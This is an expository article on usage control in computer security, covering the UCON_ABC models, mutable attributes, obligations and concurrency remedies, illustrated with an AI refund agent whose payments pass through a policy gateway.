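# Usage control: changing attributes, checks during use, and obligations

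## From checking a request to controlling a use

Usage control is a computer security approach that governs how people and programs use a resource, from the moment they request it until some time after they have finished with it. It grew out of access control, the older field concerned with who may open a file, run a program or change a record. An access control system typically decides once whether to allow a request. Usage control extends this in three ways. A permission can shrink as its holder uses it. The system can check its rules again during a use and stop it early. The rules can also require actions, such as paying, reporting or deleting a copy, where older rules could only allow or forbid. Park and Sandhu (2002), in *Towards Usage Control Models*, presented what they described as the first systematic treatment of the subject. Akaichi and Kirrane (2022), in *Usage Control Specification,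 Enforcement, and Robustness*, surveyed the field as a means of complying with data protection and copyright law.

### Subjects, objects, rights and attributes

Most of the vocabulary comes from access control. A *subject* is a person or a program running on a person's behalf. An *object* is what the subject acts on, such as a file, a database record or a printer. A *right* is the kind of action, such as read, write or delete. A program can be a subject at one moment and an object at another, since one program can start or stop a second program.

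In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) arranged all of a system's permissions in a table called the *access matrix*. Each row belongs to a subject (Lampson's word is "domain"), each column to an object, and the cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object. In his worked example, domain 1 owns file 1, can read and write it, and has given domains 2 and 3 the right to read it. If domain 3 tries to write to the file, the attempt fails because its cell contains only "read". Cells change only when somebody deliberately changes them. For instance, the owner of an object can add rights to any cell in its column, and a subject can pass on a right it holds if that right carries a marker called the copy flag.

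Most cells in such a table are empty, so real systems store it in pieces. Storing it by column gives each object an access control list, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as a list of those authorized to have access to the object. Storing it by row gives each subject a set of capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each name an object and prove that the bearer may access it.

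A system can also work out the answer to a request from *attributes*, named values attached to a subject or an object. Military security is the standard case. Every person has a clearance and every document a classification, and Sandhu and Park (2003), in *Usage Control*, write the rule for a subject *s* who wants to read an object *o* like this:

allowed(*s*, *o*, read) ⇒ clearance(*s*) ≥ classification(*o*)

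The arrow marks a necessary condition, so the system allows the reading only if the clearance is at least as high as the classification, and other rules may add conditions. The rule for writing reverses the inequality, so the clearance may be no higher than the classification. This stops a person with a high clearance from copying what she has read into a file that anyone can open. Access control lists fit the same pattern, because a list of permitted users is an attribute of the object.

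### The reference monitor and its two halves

A table of permissions has no effect unless some component enforces it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called that component the *reference monitor*. Anderson's panel was advising the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different clearances, where a legitimate user might write a program to seize control of the machine. The panel set three requirements for any mechanism that implements a reference monitor: it must be tamperproof, it must check every access, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

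These requirements are hard to meet, as the panel showed with GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor at that point, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to be sure that they all worked correctly.

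Later designs divide the monitor in two. The *policy enforcement point* (PEP) intercepts every request and sends a description of it to the *policy decision point* (PDP), which looks up the attributes it needs, evaluates the policy and returns an answer, usually permit or deny. The PEP then enforces that answer. For example, if a manager asks a banking program to approve a payment, the PEP holds the payment while the PDP compares the amount with her approval limit. Sandhu and Park describe the same division using the terms of a 1996 international standard, which calls the two parts the access control enforcement facility and the access control decision facility. The division lets an organization keep its policy in one place and apply it in many programs. It also means that, in the classic arrangement, the PDP evaluates the policy only when a PEP sends it a request.

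### What a single check misses

A classic system does nothing more once the PDP has answered "permit". Park and Sandhu set out the assumptions behind this in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004). A right exists whether or not its holder is using it, the holder can use it repeatedly until somebody revokes it, and an access continues without further checks once it has begun. These assumptions are reasonable for an employee who may consult a manual for as long as she works at the firm, but much less so for a customer who has paid to print an e-book twice.

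The matrix cell for that customer and that book shows whether the customer may print, but the matrix doesn't count printings. An administrator could delete the "print" entry after the second printing, but would have to do this every time a customer reached a limit. The seller wants a *consumable right*, which the customer uses up by exercising it. This requires an attribute that changes as a side effect of the use, such as the number of prints remaining or the money left in an account. Sandhu and Park call such attributes mutable.

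Older systems could also enforce a quota. In 1971, Lampson set his readers the exercise of building a grading program that allows each student's program at most three tries, and any programmer could have written one in his design. Sandhu and Park concede that the access matrix can in theory represent everything they propose, since earlier work had proved a formal version of it capable of any computation. They object that encoding the features this way ignores how basic they are, and that researchers had been adding them piecemeal to one variant of the matrix after another. The case for usage control therefore rests on clarity. An administrator can read and change a limit written in the policy, which is hard to do when the limit is buried in the code of a single application.

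Another difficulty is that many uses last for minutes or hours, and the facts that justified them can change in that time. Suppose a user proves her identity with a digital certificate at nine o'clock and the issuer cancels the certificate at ten. The check at nine cannot detect this, and removing her entry from the matrix would block her next request but not end the current session. Sandhu and Park propose checking the list of cancelled certificates periodically during the session and ending the session if hers appears. The change may also be in the system rather than the user, such as an attack or a rise in load that makes the operator want to serve only premium customers.

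Finally, some rules concern what must happen after the access. Akaichi and Kirrane give the example of a marketing company that downloads data on residents' electricity consumption, with their consent, and must delete the data within 10 days. At the time of the download, the company has neither kept nor broken this rule, so a PDP cannot test compliance. It can check at most whether the company has agreed to delete the data, which doesn't guarantee that the company will do so. In 2002, Park and Sandhu handled such duties by having the system verify the agreement before it granted the right.

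An action that somebody must perform is an *obligation*, but writers disagree about which actions the word covers. Akaichi and Kirrane report that some use it only for actions due after access, and use "provision" for actions required beforehand, such as accepting a licence. More specific terms avoid the confusion. A pre-obligation is due before the use, an ongoing obligation during it, and a post-obligation after it.

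### The proposal of 2002

Park and Sandhu developed usage control by looking at three fields that had developed separately. Traditional access control protected a closed system, with known users and a reference monitor on the server. Trust management used credentials to decide on requests from strangers. Digital rights management tried to control music and books after they reached the customer's machine, which required a monitor there. Park and Sandhu argued that one model should cover all three fields, as well as privacy, which none of them dealt with directly.

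In their first version, from 2002, they classed the number of uses remaining as a "dynamic condition" and defined obligations as things to do after obtaining or exercising a right. By 2004, in the version that became standard, the count had become a mutable attribute, and obligations had become things to do before or during the use. Sandhu and Park kept the two halves of the reference monitor but extended both. The deciding half evaluates obligations and conditions alongside attributes, and the enforcing half also monitors whether people perform their obligations and updates attributes during the use.

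### A running example: the refund agent

Suppose that a company has overcharged some of its customers and gives the job of refunding them to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software. The company sets these rules:

- The agent may pay refunds to overcharged customers from a total budget of $500.
- It may read customer records while the task is open.
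- It must notify a supervisor within 1 hour of any refund of $200 or more.
- If it exports a list of customers, it must delete the list within 24 hours of making it.

The agent is the subject. The objects are the customers' accounts, their records and the exported list, and the rights are to refund, read, export and delete. All the agent's calls to the payment system and the customer database pass through a gateway, which serves as the PEP and sends each request to a PDP. Unlike the other objects, the exported list does not exist until the agent exercises a right. Park and Sandhu call such an object a derivative object and hold that it needs control just as the original does.

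The four rules contain more than four parts, and the parts are of different kinds.

| Part of the policy | Kind | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| The customer was overcharged | Attribute test | A mark on the customer's account, an attribute of the object |
| The refund is no larger than the remaining budget | Attribute test | The agent's remaining budget, an attribute of the subject that starts at $500 |
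| Each refund reduces the remaining budget by its amount | Update | The same attribute, which changes through use |
| The task is open | Condition | The status of the task in the company's task system |
| Reading stops if the task closes | Ongoing check | The same condition, tested again while the agent is reading |
| Notify a supervisor within 1 hour of a refund of $200 or more | Obligation | An action due after the refund |
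| Delete the exported list within 24 hours | Obligation | An action due after the export |

In the UCON models, an *authorization* is a test on attributes, and a *condition* is a test on the surroundings that does not depend on the attributes of the subject or object. The table treats the task's status as a condition because it belongs neither to the agent nor to any customer record, but a designer could equally store it as an attribute of the agent. Park and Sandhu accept that the distinction is not sharp, and note that a system's architect may treat a computer's network address as an attribute of the user or as a condition indicating where the user is. Both obligations in the table fall due after the use that creates them, and the 2004 paper leaves duties that affect only future requests outside its core models.

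For example, the agent might refund $120 at 09:00, which leaves $380 of the budget. At 09:20 it refunds $230, which leaves $150 and makes a notification due by 10:20. At 09:30 it exports a list of the customers it still has to deal with, and must delete that list by 09:30 the next day. At 09:40 it asks to refund $180, and the gateway refuses, although it would have allowed the same request at 09:00. At 11:00 the supervisor closes the task while the agent is halfway through reading a customer's record. The agent must stop reading, but it must still delete the list.

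## The authorizations, obligations and conditions of UCON_ABC

UCON_ABC, which Park and Sandhu published in 2004, is a family of small models of usage control. ABC stands for authorizations, obligations (the "B") and conditions. The models differ in what kind of test the system makes, when it makes the test, and whether any attributes change as a result. Park and Sandhu call them core models because they cover only the decision about a request and the use that follows. They leave out who writes the rules, how administrators assign attributes, and how one person delegates a right to another.

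### The eight components

The model has eight components: subjects (S), objects (O), rights (R), subject attributes (ATT(S)), object attributes (ATT(O)), authorizations, obligations and conditions. Most of these come from older access control, but the system now determines whether a right exists when the subject attempts the access, rather than reading it from the cell of a matrix. Park and Sandhu argue that this is closer to real systems, where an access list may name a group and the system looks up a user's membership only when she asks for the file. The disadvantage is that an auditor has to work out which of a subject's requests would succeed, because she can't read the subject's rights from a row of the matrix.

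Attributes need not include a name. A customer with prepaid credit can stay anonymous, since the system only has to check the credit. An attribute can also belong to an object and a right together, as when an e-book costs $10 to read but $15 to read and print.

Park and Sandhu also distinguish three subject roles. In the refund example, the agent is a consumer subject, the company is a provider subject, and the customers are "identifiee" subjects because the records describe them. They think all three parties should eventually have a say in how an object is used, but the core models cover only what the consumer may do. If a customer objected to the agent reading her record, her objection would affect the agent's access only if the company wrote it into the policy.

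Authorizations, obligations and conditions are all predicates, functions that return true or false. Authorizations test attributes, obligations test whether somebody has performed a required action, and conditions test the surroundings. Attributes can determine which obligations and conditions apply to a request, but by definition the obligations and conditions do not test attributes.

### Rules for allowing and stopping

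The rule for authorizations before a use is:

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

The system may let subject *s* exercise right *r* on object *o* only if preA, the pre-authorization predicate, is true of their attributes. For authorizations during a use there are two rules:

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ true

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

The first of these sets no condition, so a model with only ongoing authorizations allows every request. The second ends the use if the ongoing predicate, onA, becomes false (¬ means "not"). Designers would normally combine the two kinds of model, since it makes little sense to watch for a certificate's cancellation if nobody checked the certificate at the start.

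The arrows point in opposite directions. Failing onA is sufficient to end a use, but passing preA is only necessary to begin one. Sandhu and Park explain that they chose a necessary condition so that designers could combine models, each contributing its own requirements. They compare this to the Bell-LaPadula model of 1973, a formal model of military security in which a reader has to satisfy the rule on clearances and also a separate rule on names:

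allowed(*s*, *o*, read) ⇒ (id(*s*), read) ∈ ACL(*o*)

Here id(*s*) is the reader's name and ACL(*o*) is the document's access control list, a set of pairs of names and rights. If the clearance rule were a sufficient condition, an officer with the highest clearance could read every document, even if its list omitted her. Because both rules are necessary conditions, a reader must satisfy both, and any further rule can only make the policy stricter.

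However, none of these rules requires a monitor to permit anything, so a monitor that refused every request would comply with them all. In *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control* (2005), Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues restated the models in temporal logic and made refusal the explicit default. Their policies describe when the system may grant a permission, and the system refuses any request that no policy enables.

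Necessary conditions also make alternatives awkward to express. Suppose one rule lets managers open a file and another lets auditors open it. If both rules are necessary conditions, only someone who is both a manager and an auditor can open the file. To admit either group, the policy writer has to put the "or" inside a single predicate. Zhang and colleagues instead write a separate policy for each alternative and require a request to satisfy at least one.

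### Selecting obligations and conditions, then testing them

The model represents an obligation as a triple of the person who must act, the thing they must act on, and the action. For example, (*s*, licence agreement, agree) means that the requester *s* must agree to the licence. Somebody other than the requester may have to act, as when a parent must approve a child's membership of a website or a patient must consent before a surgeon can operate.

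The system first selects the obligations that apply to the request, using a function called getPreOBL. It then tests each one with a function called preFulfilled, which returns true if the person has performed the action. The predicate preB is true if every selected obligation passes:

preB(*s*, *o*, *r*) = ⋀ preFulfilled(*obs*, *obo*, *ob*), for all (*obs*, *obo*, *ob*) in getPreOBL(*s*, *o*, *r*)

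allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preB(*s*, *o*, *r*)

The symbol ⋀ joins the tests with "and". If getPreOBL selects nothing, preB is true by definition.

Ongoing obligations have a fourth element, a time or event such as "always", "every 30 minutes" or "every 20 pages". It determines when the person must act, and the model leaves open how often the system checks. The functions getOnOBL and onFulfilled select and test these obligations, and the use ends if any of them fails:

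stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onB(*s*, *o*, *r*)

Conditions follow the same pattern. Before use, getPreCON selects the conditions that apply and preConChecked tests each against the current state of the system, which gives the rule allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preC(*s*, *o*, *r*). During use, getOnCON and onConChecked select and test conditions in the same way, and the use ends if the combined predicate onC becomes false.

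Park and Sandhu treat the selection of obligations as an abstract function and leave its details to the implementer, which can hide part of a policy. Casbin, an open-source access control library with a UCON extension, keeps authorization rules in a policy file, but developers add obligations and conditions in program code. An administrator who reads only the file would miss them, which weakens the case for writing limits in a policy.

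### The grid of 16 models

Each model in the family combines three choices. The system can base its decision on authorizations, obligations or conditions. It can decide before the use (pre) or during it (on). It can leave all attributes unchanged (0), or update them before the use (1), during it (2) or after it (3). This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations, of which Park and Sandhu keep 16.

| Decision | No update (0) | Update before (1) | Update during (2) | Update after (3) |
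|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization before use (preA) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorization during use (onA) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obligation before use (preB) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obligation during use (onB) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition before use (preC) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Condition during use (onC) | Yes | No | No | No |

The name of a model combines its row and column. For instance, preA1 checks authorizations and updates attributes before use, as when a shop deducts the price of a song before playing it.

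Six of the eight empty cells are in the rows for conditions because, by definition, evaluating a condition cannot update an attribute of the subject or object. The values that conditions test do change, such as the time or the building a user is in, but a subject does not directly control them the way it controls a credit balance.

The remaining empty cells are preA2 and preB2, in which the system decides before the use but updates attributes during it. Park and Sandhu argue that without a check during the use, such an update can influence only later requests, so the system can postpone the update until the use ends. This overlooks other uses already in progress. Suppose the refund agent pays two long batches of refunds at once from the same budget. The gateway checks the budget throughout the second batch, but only at the start of the first. If the first batch reduces the budget only when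 it finishes, the gateway will check the second batch against a figure that is too high.

Zhang and colleagues include both missing models "for generality" and observe that updates during one access may affect other ongoing accesses by the same subject or to the same object. Park and Sandhu had excluded these models only because they considered them unlikely to be useful in practice. That description is more defensible than "not applicable", Sandhu's label for all the empty cells in his lecture slides.

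### Four policies in the notation

The rule that compares a reader's clearance with a document's classification is a preA0 policy, since the system decides before the use and changes no attributes. Its full statement begins with a set *L* of security labels. The function clearance: S → *L* gives each subject a label, and classification: O → *L* gives each object one. The sign ≥ means "dominates", and some labels may be incomparable. For example, if labels include a department as well as a level, an officer labelled "secret, navy" could not read a document labelled "secret, army", or the reverse, because neither label dominates the other.

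A licence agreement that users accept only once is a preB1 policy. Each subject has an attribute, registered, with the value yes or no:

getPreOBL(*s*, *o*, *r*) = {(*s*, licence agreement, agree)} if registered(*s*) = no, and ∅ if registered(*s*) = yes

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preB(*s*, *o*, *r*)

preUpdate(registered(*s*)): registered(*s*) = yes

On a user's first request, the system selects the agreement as her obligation and refuses access until she accepts it. It then sets her attribute registered(*s*) to yes. On her second request, it selects the empty set, ∅, so preB is true without further action from her. Without the attribute, the system would have to ask her every time. Park and Sandhu classify this as an obligation policy because the attribute affects only which obligation applies. If the rule directly tested whether registered(*s*) was yes, it would be an authorization.

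Their example of an ongoing obligation is a free internet service whose users must keep an advertisement window open. This is an onB0 policy:

getOnOBL(*s*, *o*, *r*) = {(*s*, advertisement window, keep open, always)}

The rule for allowing access requires nothing, so the user can connect without doing anything first. If she closes the window, onB becomes false and the service disconnects her. The word "always" describes her duty to keep the window open, and a system that checked only once a minute could miss a breach if she closed it for 30 seconds.

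Shift hours require a combined model, preC0onC0, because an employee must neither start work outside her shift nor continue after it ends. The attribute shift(*s*) is either day or night:

getPreCON(*s*, *o*, *r*) = getOnCON(*s*, *o*, *r*) = {currentT ∈ dayH} if shift(*s*) = day, and {currentT ∈ nightH} if shift(*s*) = night

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preC(*s*, *o*, *r*)

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onC(*s*, *o*, *r*)

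If dayH runs from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., a day worker who opens a file at 3:50 p.m. passes the first check but loses access at 4 p.m. Her shift determines which hours apply, and the system then checks only the time.

### One hospital rule written three ways

Park and Sandhu call the line between attributes and conditions "somewhat fuzzy" and illustrate the overlap with a rule that a junior doctor may operate only when a senior doctor is present. The rule can be written as a condition that compares the current time with the senior doctors' duty hours, or as an obligation that requires a senior doctor to have agreed to be present. It can also be written as an authorization that checks whether an attribute of the junior doctor, the set of senior doctors on duty, is non-empty.

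These versions can give different answers. Suppose the only senior doctor on the roster has gone home ill without telling anyone, and had not agreed to attend the operation. The condition is true because the time is within her duty hours. The obligation fails because no senior doctor has agreed to be there. Whether the authorization succeeds depends on whether somebody has removed her from the set. Choosing an encoding therefore means choosing which evidence the hospital trusts. All three versions check only before the operation, so a senior doctor leaving halfway through would not change any of their results.

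The condition version does not fit the model's definitions. Conditions are supposed to contain no attributes, but this one contains the start and end of each senior doctor's duty, which Park and Sandhu list among the subject attributes. The authorization version requires the operating doctor to be a junior, so, read literally, it prevents senior doctors from operating. The intended rule is that a doctor must either not be a junior or have a senior doctor present.

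Park and Sandhu regard the choice of encodings as a strength and say they never aimed at an airtight distinction between the models. That is reasonable for a framework meant to cover many existing systems. But the choice affects which models in the grid apply, because the system can update a fact as a result of use if the designer stores it as an attribute, but not if the designer stores it as a condition.

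### Encoding the refund agent

The refund rule needs an amount, and a UCON_ABC request has no place for one, since it consists only of a subject, an object and a right. Park and Sandhu handle prices by attaching them to the object and right together, and the same method works here if each customer is due a fixed refund. For the agent *a* and a customer's account *c*:

allowed(*a*, *c*, refund) ⇒ overcharged(*c*) = yes ∧ budget(*a*) ≥ amount(*c*, refund)

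preUpdate(budget(*a*)): budget(*a*) = budget(*a*) − amount(*c*, refund)

The sign ∧ means "and". The model is preA1. At 09:40 the remaining budget is $150 and the amount is $180, so the second test fails and the gateway refuses. The rule also lacks an update to clear the mark on the account after a refund, so the agent could refund the same customer twice unless the company added one.

The policy for reading records is preC0onC0, like the one for shift hours. Both selection functions return the condition that the task is open, so the agent can begin reading only while the task is open and must stop at 11:00, when the supervisor closes it. The company's rules apply this condition only to reading, so they would let the agent keep paying refunds after 11:00 if it had enough budget left.

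The duty to notify a supervisor within an hour only partly fits the model. The selection function can use the amount to pick out refunds of $200 or more, and the triple (*a*, supervisor, notify) describes the action, but neither kind of obligation fits the deadline. A pre-obligation would require the agent to notify the supervisor before paying, which is a different policy. An ongoing obligation would apply only while the refund was in progress, which takes seconds. The notification for the 09:20 refund is due at 10:20, when the refund has already finished and the system can no longer stop it.

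The duty to delete the exported list within 24 hours has the same problem. The list does not exist yet when the agent asks to export it, so the gateway cannot require its deletion before allowing the export.

### Obligations that fall due later

Park and Sandhu call duties of this kind *global obligations*. Their examples include paying a monthly bill for music and submitting a monthly evaluation report to keep a digital library subscription. They leave global obligations out of the core models because every decision in those models concerns a particular request. A pre-obligation can prevent a use and an ongoing obligation can end one, but a duty due next month can affect only later requests.

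They also exclude what they call duties, which a person has regardless of any request, such as a developer's duty to write a weekly progress report. The refund agent's tasks are not duties in this sense, because each arises from a particular refund or export.

The company could approximate a global obligation with an attribute that blocks later requests:

allowed(*a*, *c*, refund) ⇒ overdue(*a*) = no

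If the agent had not notified the supervisor by 10:20, the attribute would change to yes and the gateway would refuse further refunds. But mutable attributes in UCON_ABC change as a consequence of access, and this one would change because a deadline had passed, so the company would need a timer outside the core model. The threat of refusal also has no effect once the agent has no more requests to make. That may be the case when the list is due for deletion at 09:30 the next day, long after the task has closed.

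In 2005, Zhang and colleagues also left out obligations due after an access, which they called post-obligations and assigned to administrative models that they planned to develop later. In *A general obligation model and continuity* (2008), Katt, Zhang and colleagues argued that UCON oversimplified the usage session, the period from a request to the end of the use it starts, and that existing implementations lacked comprehensive enforcement during use. They added continuous usage sessions, which let policies express a wider range of obligations, and designed a configurable enforcement engine with a prototype for a healthcare information system.

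For the refund agent, any such extension would have to keep a record, after the refund or export was over, of which actions were still due, from whom and by when. According to *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), most proposed solutions do not model the "state of affairs", a record of past use that lets a system monitor obligations and check compliance.

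## Attributes that change as rights are used

The refund agent's limit depends on one attribute, budget(*a*), which falls each time the agent pays a refund. Park, Zhang and Sandhu (2004), in *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, classify attributes by what changes them. The budget is *mutable* because refunds change it, whereas an *immutable* attribute changes only when somebody, usually a security officer, decides to change it. That person may also be a user, as when parents limit a child's spending in an online music shop to $20 a month. Many limits combine the two kinds. In this example, the $20 is immutable, even though the parents can raise it, while the amount the child has spent this month is mutable.

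Mutable attributes also differ in how long they last. A persistent attribute, such as the agent's budget, carries over from one use to the next. A temporary attribute, such as the starting time of a phone call, exists for a single use. Park and colleagues list five purposes that mutable attributes serve, but don't claim the list is complete.

| Purpose | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping two steps apart, or together | A clerk who prepared a cheque may not also issue it | The cheque's record of who prepared it |
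| Using up a right, or earning one | A user may burn the same list of songs to CD 10 times; a nurse may take part in an operation after observing five | The number of burnings left; the nurse's count of observations |
| Ending a use at once | When more than 100 connections are open, the service ends the one that has been idle longest | The number of connections and the time each user was last active |
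| Recording an obligation | A user accepts a licence agreement only once | Whether the user has registered |
| Confining a user during the work | An officer's working clearance rises as she reads | Her clearance |

### Updating before, during or after the use

A shop that charges a fixed price for each use knows the price in advance, so it can deduct the money first. It checks that the customer has enough credit:

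allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ credit(*s*) ≥ value(*o*, *r*)

If she has, it subtracts the price before the use begins:

preUpdate(credit(*s*)): credit(*s*) = credit(*s*) − value(*o*, *r*)

A customer with $25 of credit can read an e-book twice if each reading costs $10, and the shop refuses her third request because she has only $5 left. The refund policy has the same form.

A music library that charges its members $1 an hour can't do this, because nobody knows the cost until the member stops listening. Park and Sandhu therefore add it up afterwards:

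allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ member(*s*) ≠ ∅

postUpdate(expense(*s*)): expense(*s*) = expense(*s*) + value(*o*, *r*) × usageT(*s*)

Here usageT(*s*) is the length of the session, so three hours of music add $3 to the bill. The delay in updating the bill is harmless because the rule checks only membership. If the library also capped each member's monthly bill, a member $1 below the cap could listen all night before the system charged for any of it.

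Prepaid time presents both difficulties, since the length of the use is unknown and the credit can run out before the use ends. Park and Sandhu propose deducting credit periodically during the use, which prevents overuse if the system also checks the balance and ends the session when nothing is left. The error can be no larger than the interval between deductions. For example, a system that deducts every 10 minutes for the time just past could give a customer with 45 minutes of credit a 50-minute session.

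Park and colleagues handle a prepaid phonecard differently, using two temporary attributes:

allowed(*s*, *o*, connect) ⇒ cardBal(*s*) ≥ value(*o*)

preUpdate(allowedT(*s*)): allowedT(*s*) = cardBal(*s*) / value(*o*)

onUpdate(usageT(*s*)): usageT(*s*) = usageT(*s*) + 1

stopped(*s*, *o*, connect) ⇐ usageT(*s*) > allowedT(*s*)

postUpdate(cardBal(*s*)): cardBal(*s*) = cardBal(*s*) − usageT(*s*) × value(*o*)

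With $5 on the card and a price of 10 cents a minute, the system calculates at the start that the caller has 50 minutes. It counts the minutes during the call and reduces the balance only when the call ends. This works for one call at a time, but if two people use the same card at once, the system reads a balance of $5 for each and allows each 50 minutes. When to update an attribute therefore depends on when the amount is known and on which other decisions will depend on the attribute in the meantime.

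### When reading changes later rights

The rising clearance, known as the high watermark policy, needs its update before the use. An administrator gives each officer a maximum clearance, but she starts work at the lowest label. The maximum determines what she may read:

allowed(*s*, *o*, read) ⇒ maxClearance(*s*) ≥ classification(*o*)

Before she reads a document, the system raises her working clearance if the document requires it:

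preUpdate(clearance(*s*)): clearance(*s*) = LUB(clearance(*s*), classification(*o*))

LUB stands for "least upper bound", the lowest label that dominates two given labels. For example, if an officer with a top-secret maximum opens a secret report, her working clearance rises from unclassified to secret. The rule against writing to a lower label then stops her from editing an unclassified memo that she could have edited before. If the system raised her clearance only after she closed the report, she could copy from it into the memo while both were open.

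Reading the report does not affect what she may read next, because the reading rule tests only her maximum. The Chinese Wall policy, which stops information passing between competing companies, does restrict later reading. The system groups competitors into classes and records which companies and classes each person has read about:

allowed(*s*, *o*, read) ⇒ company(*o*) ∈ readCompanies(*s*) ∨ class(*o*) ∉ readClasses(*s*)

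A consultant who has not read any files on two rival oil companies may open a file on either one. Once she does, the system adds that company and the class of oil companies to her attributes, and refuses her the other company's files. Nobody has to decide in advance which client she will work for. However, attributes that change this way make it harder to prove what a subject might eventually be able to access.

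### Spending the same budget twice

Suppose the refund agent starts with its full $500 budget and asks to pay three $200 refunds. The first reduces the budget to $300 and the second to $100. The gateway refuses the third because only $100 is left.

Suppose the agent divides its work between two sub-agents, A and B, which run in parallel and share its budget. Each asks to pay a $300 refund, and the gateway handles both requests at the same time.

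| Step | Request from A | Request from B | Stored budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway reads $500 and approves | | $500 |
| 2 | | Gateway reads $500 and approves | $500 |
| 3 | Gateway pays $300 and stores 500 − 300 | | $200 |
| 4 | | Gateway pays $300 and stores 500 − 300 | $200 |

The company has paid $600 from a budget of $500, but its records show $200 remaining, so the gateway would also approve a further refund of $200. The gateway applied the policy correctly to each request taken alone, but the second check used a figure that was about to change.

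Park and Sandhu's notation doesn't rule this out, because it places the update before the use but allows other events between the check and the update. They mention that an update may involve obtaining a lock, and leave such details to whoever builds the system.

### Closing the gap between check and update

One remedy is to make the check and the update a single *atomic* operation, which no other request can interrupt. Databases and processors offer one called compare-and-swap. For A's request, the gateway tells the database to replace $500 with $200, but only if the stored value is still $500. The database makes the change. When the gateway sends the same instruction for B, the database rejects it because the stored value is now $200. The gateway then reads the budget again and refuses B's refund.

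The deduction has to come before the payment, so a failed payment leaves the budget $300 lower although no customer has received anything. The gateway can restore the money if the payment system reports a definite failure. After a timeout, however, the gateway can't tell whether the payment went through. The agent can overspend if the gateway restores the $300 and the payment succeeded, or lose $300 of its budget if the gateway restores nothing and the payment failed.

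In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language for AI agents that never restores a used permission. Its enforcement program counts the use before the agent's tool runs, and the use still counts if the tool fails. In their main example, an agent may email a report once, and if the mail server fails, the agent cannot try again. This protects the limit but can leave the task undone. They proved the program's main properties using Lean, a tool for checking mathematical proofs, but the proofs assume that the system handles one call at a time, so they don't cover the race between A and B.

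Another remedy is a lock. The gateway locks the budget for A's request, checks it, makes the payment, subtracts the $300 and releases the lock. B's request waits for the lock, then fails because only $200 remains. If A's payment definitely fails, the gateway just releases the lock, since it has not yet deducted anything. But a payment that hangs for a minute delays every other refund for a minute, including a $20 refund that the budget could cover either way. The lock also needs a time limit in case the gateway crashes while holding it. If A's payment completes after the lock expires, the gateway may already have read $500 for B's request, so the same race can occur.

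Reservation avoids holding the lock during the payment. The gateway keeps two figures, the money available and the money reserved, and proceeds as follows:

1. In one atomic step, it moves $300 from available to reserved, leaving $200 available.
2. It makes the payment. B's request arrives meanwhile and fails, but a $20 refund would succeed.
3. If the payment succeeds, the gateway commits the reservation by marking the $300 as spent. If the payment fails, the gateway releases the money and $500 is available again.

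In the second case, the gateway has refused B because of a payment that never happened, so B needs to know it can ask again later. A timeout leaves the $300 reserved until somebody finds out what happened to the payment. Releasing the money automatically after, say, 10 minutes would bring back the risk of overspending.

None of the three remedies reveals whether a payment that timed out went through. To find out, the gateway needs support from the payment system, usually through an *idempotency key*, a label that the gateway attaches to a payment. If a second request arrives with the same label, the payment system returns the result of the first instead of paying again. The gateway can then safely repeat a request until it gets an answer, and commit or release the reservation accordingly.

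### Widening a permission can remove a right

Limits on use also complicate changes to a policy. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent with two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. Agenra counts each deletion against the first matching permission in the list that still has uses left, so the agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission, and the agent can't delete B afterwards. It can, however, delete A a second time, which the original policy prevented.

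A better way of choosing permissions would not solve the problem in general. If one single-use permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent begins with A, the system must use up one of them without knowing whether B or C will come next. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check revisions before they take effect. Raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list never blocks a sequence of calls that used to work, but it may allow too much. In the email example, raising the limit on sending preserved every old workflow but also allowed a second email.

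### Credentials that can be used once

A central budget suits a company with one gateway. A limit is harder to enforce when people carry their permissions as signed digital files, because files are easy to copy. In *Consumable Credentials in Linear-Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007) worked on such a system for office doors that open with a smartphone. The phone collects signed credentials and assembles them into a formal proof that its owner may enter, and a computer at the door checks the proof. The researchers wanted an employee to be able to let a visitor open her office once.

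Ordinary logic is unsuited to credentials with limited uses, because a proof can use the same fact any number of times. In *linear logic*, an inference uses up its premises. Bowers and colleagues write Γ; Δ ⊢ *F* to mean that *F* follows from the credentials in Γ, which can be used any number of times, and the consumable credentials in Δ, each used exactly once. A single $10 credential therefore cannot pay for two $10 items in the same proof. But this limit applies only within one proof, so the holder could use a copy of the credential in another.

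To prevent this, each consumable credential specifies a *ratifier*, a server that counts its uses and must approve each one. Each approval is valid only for a particular proof, which contains a number the door's computer generated for that request, so the holder cannot attach the approval to a different proof.

Bowers and colleagues also had to decide when a credential counts as spent. If it were spent whenever the phone tried it in a proof, the search for a proof would waste most credentials, because most attempts fail. If it were spent when the door checked the proof, the same proof would be valid at one moment and invalid at the next. They chose to count it as spent after the phone completes the proof but before the door checks it.

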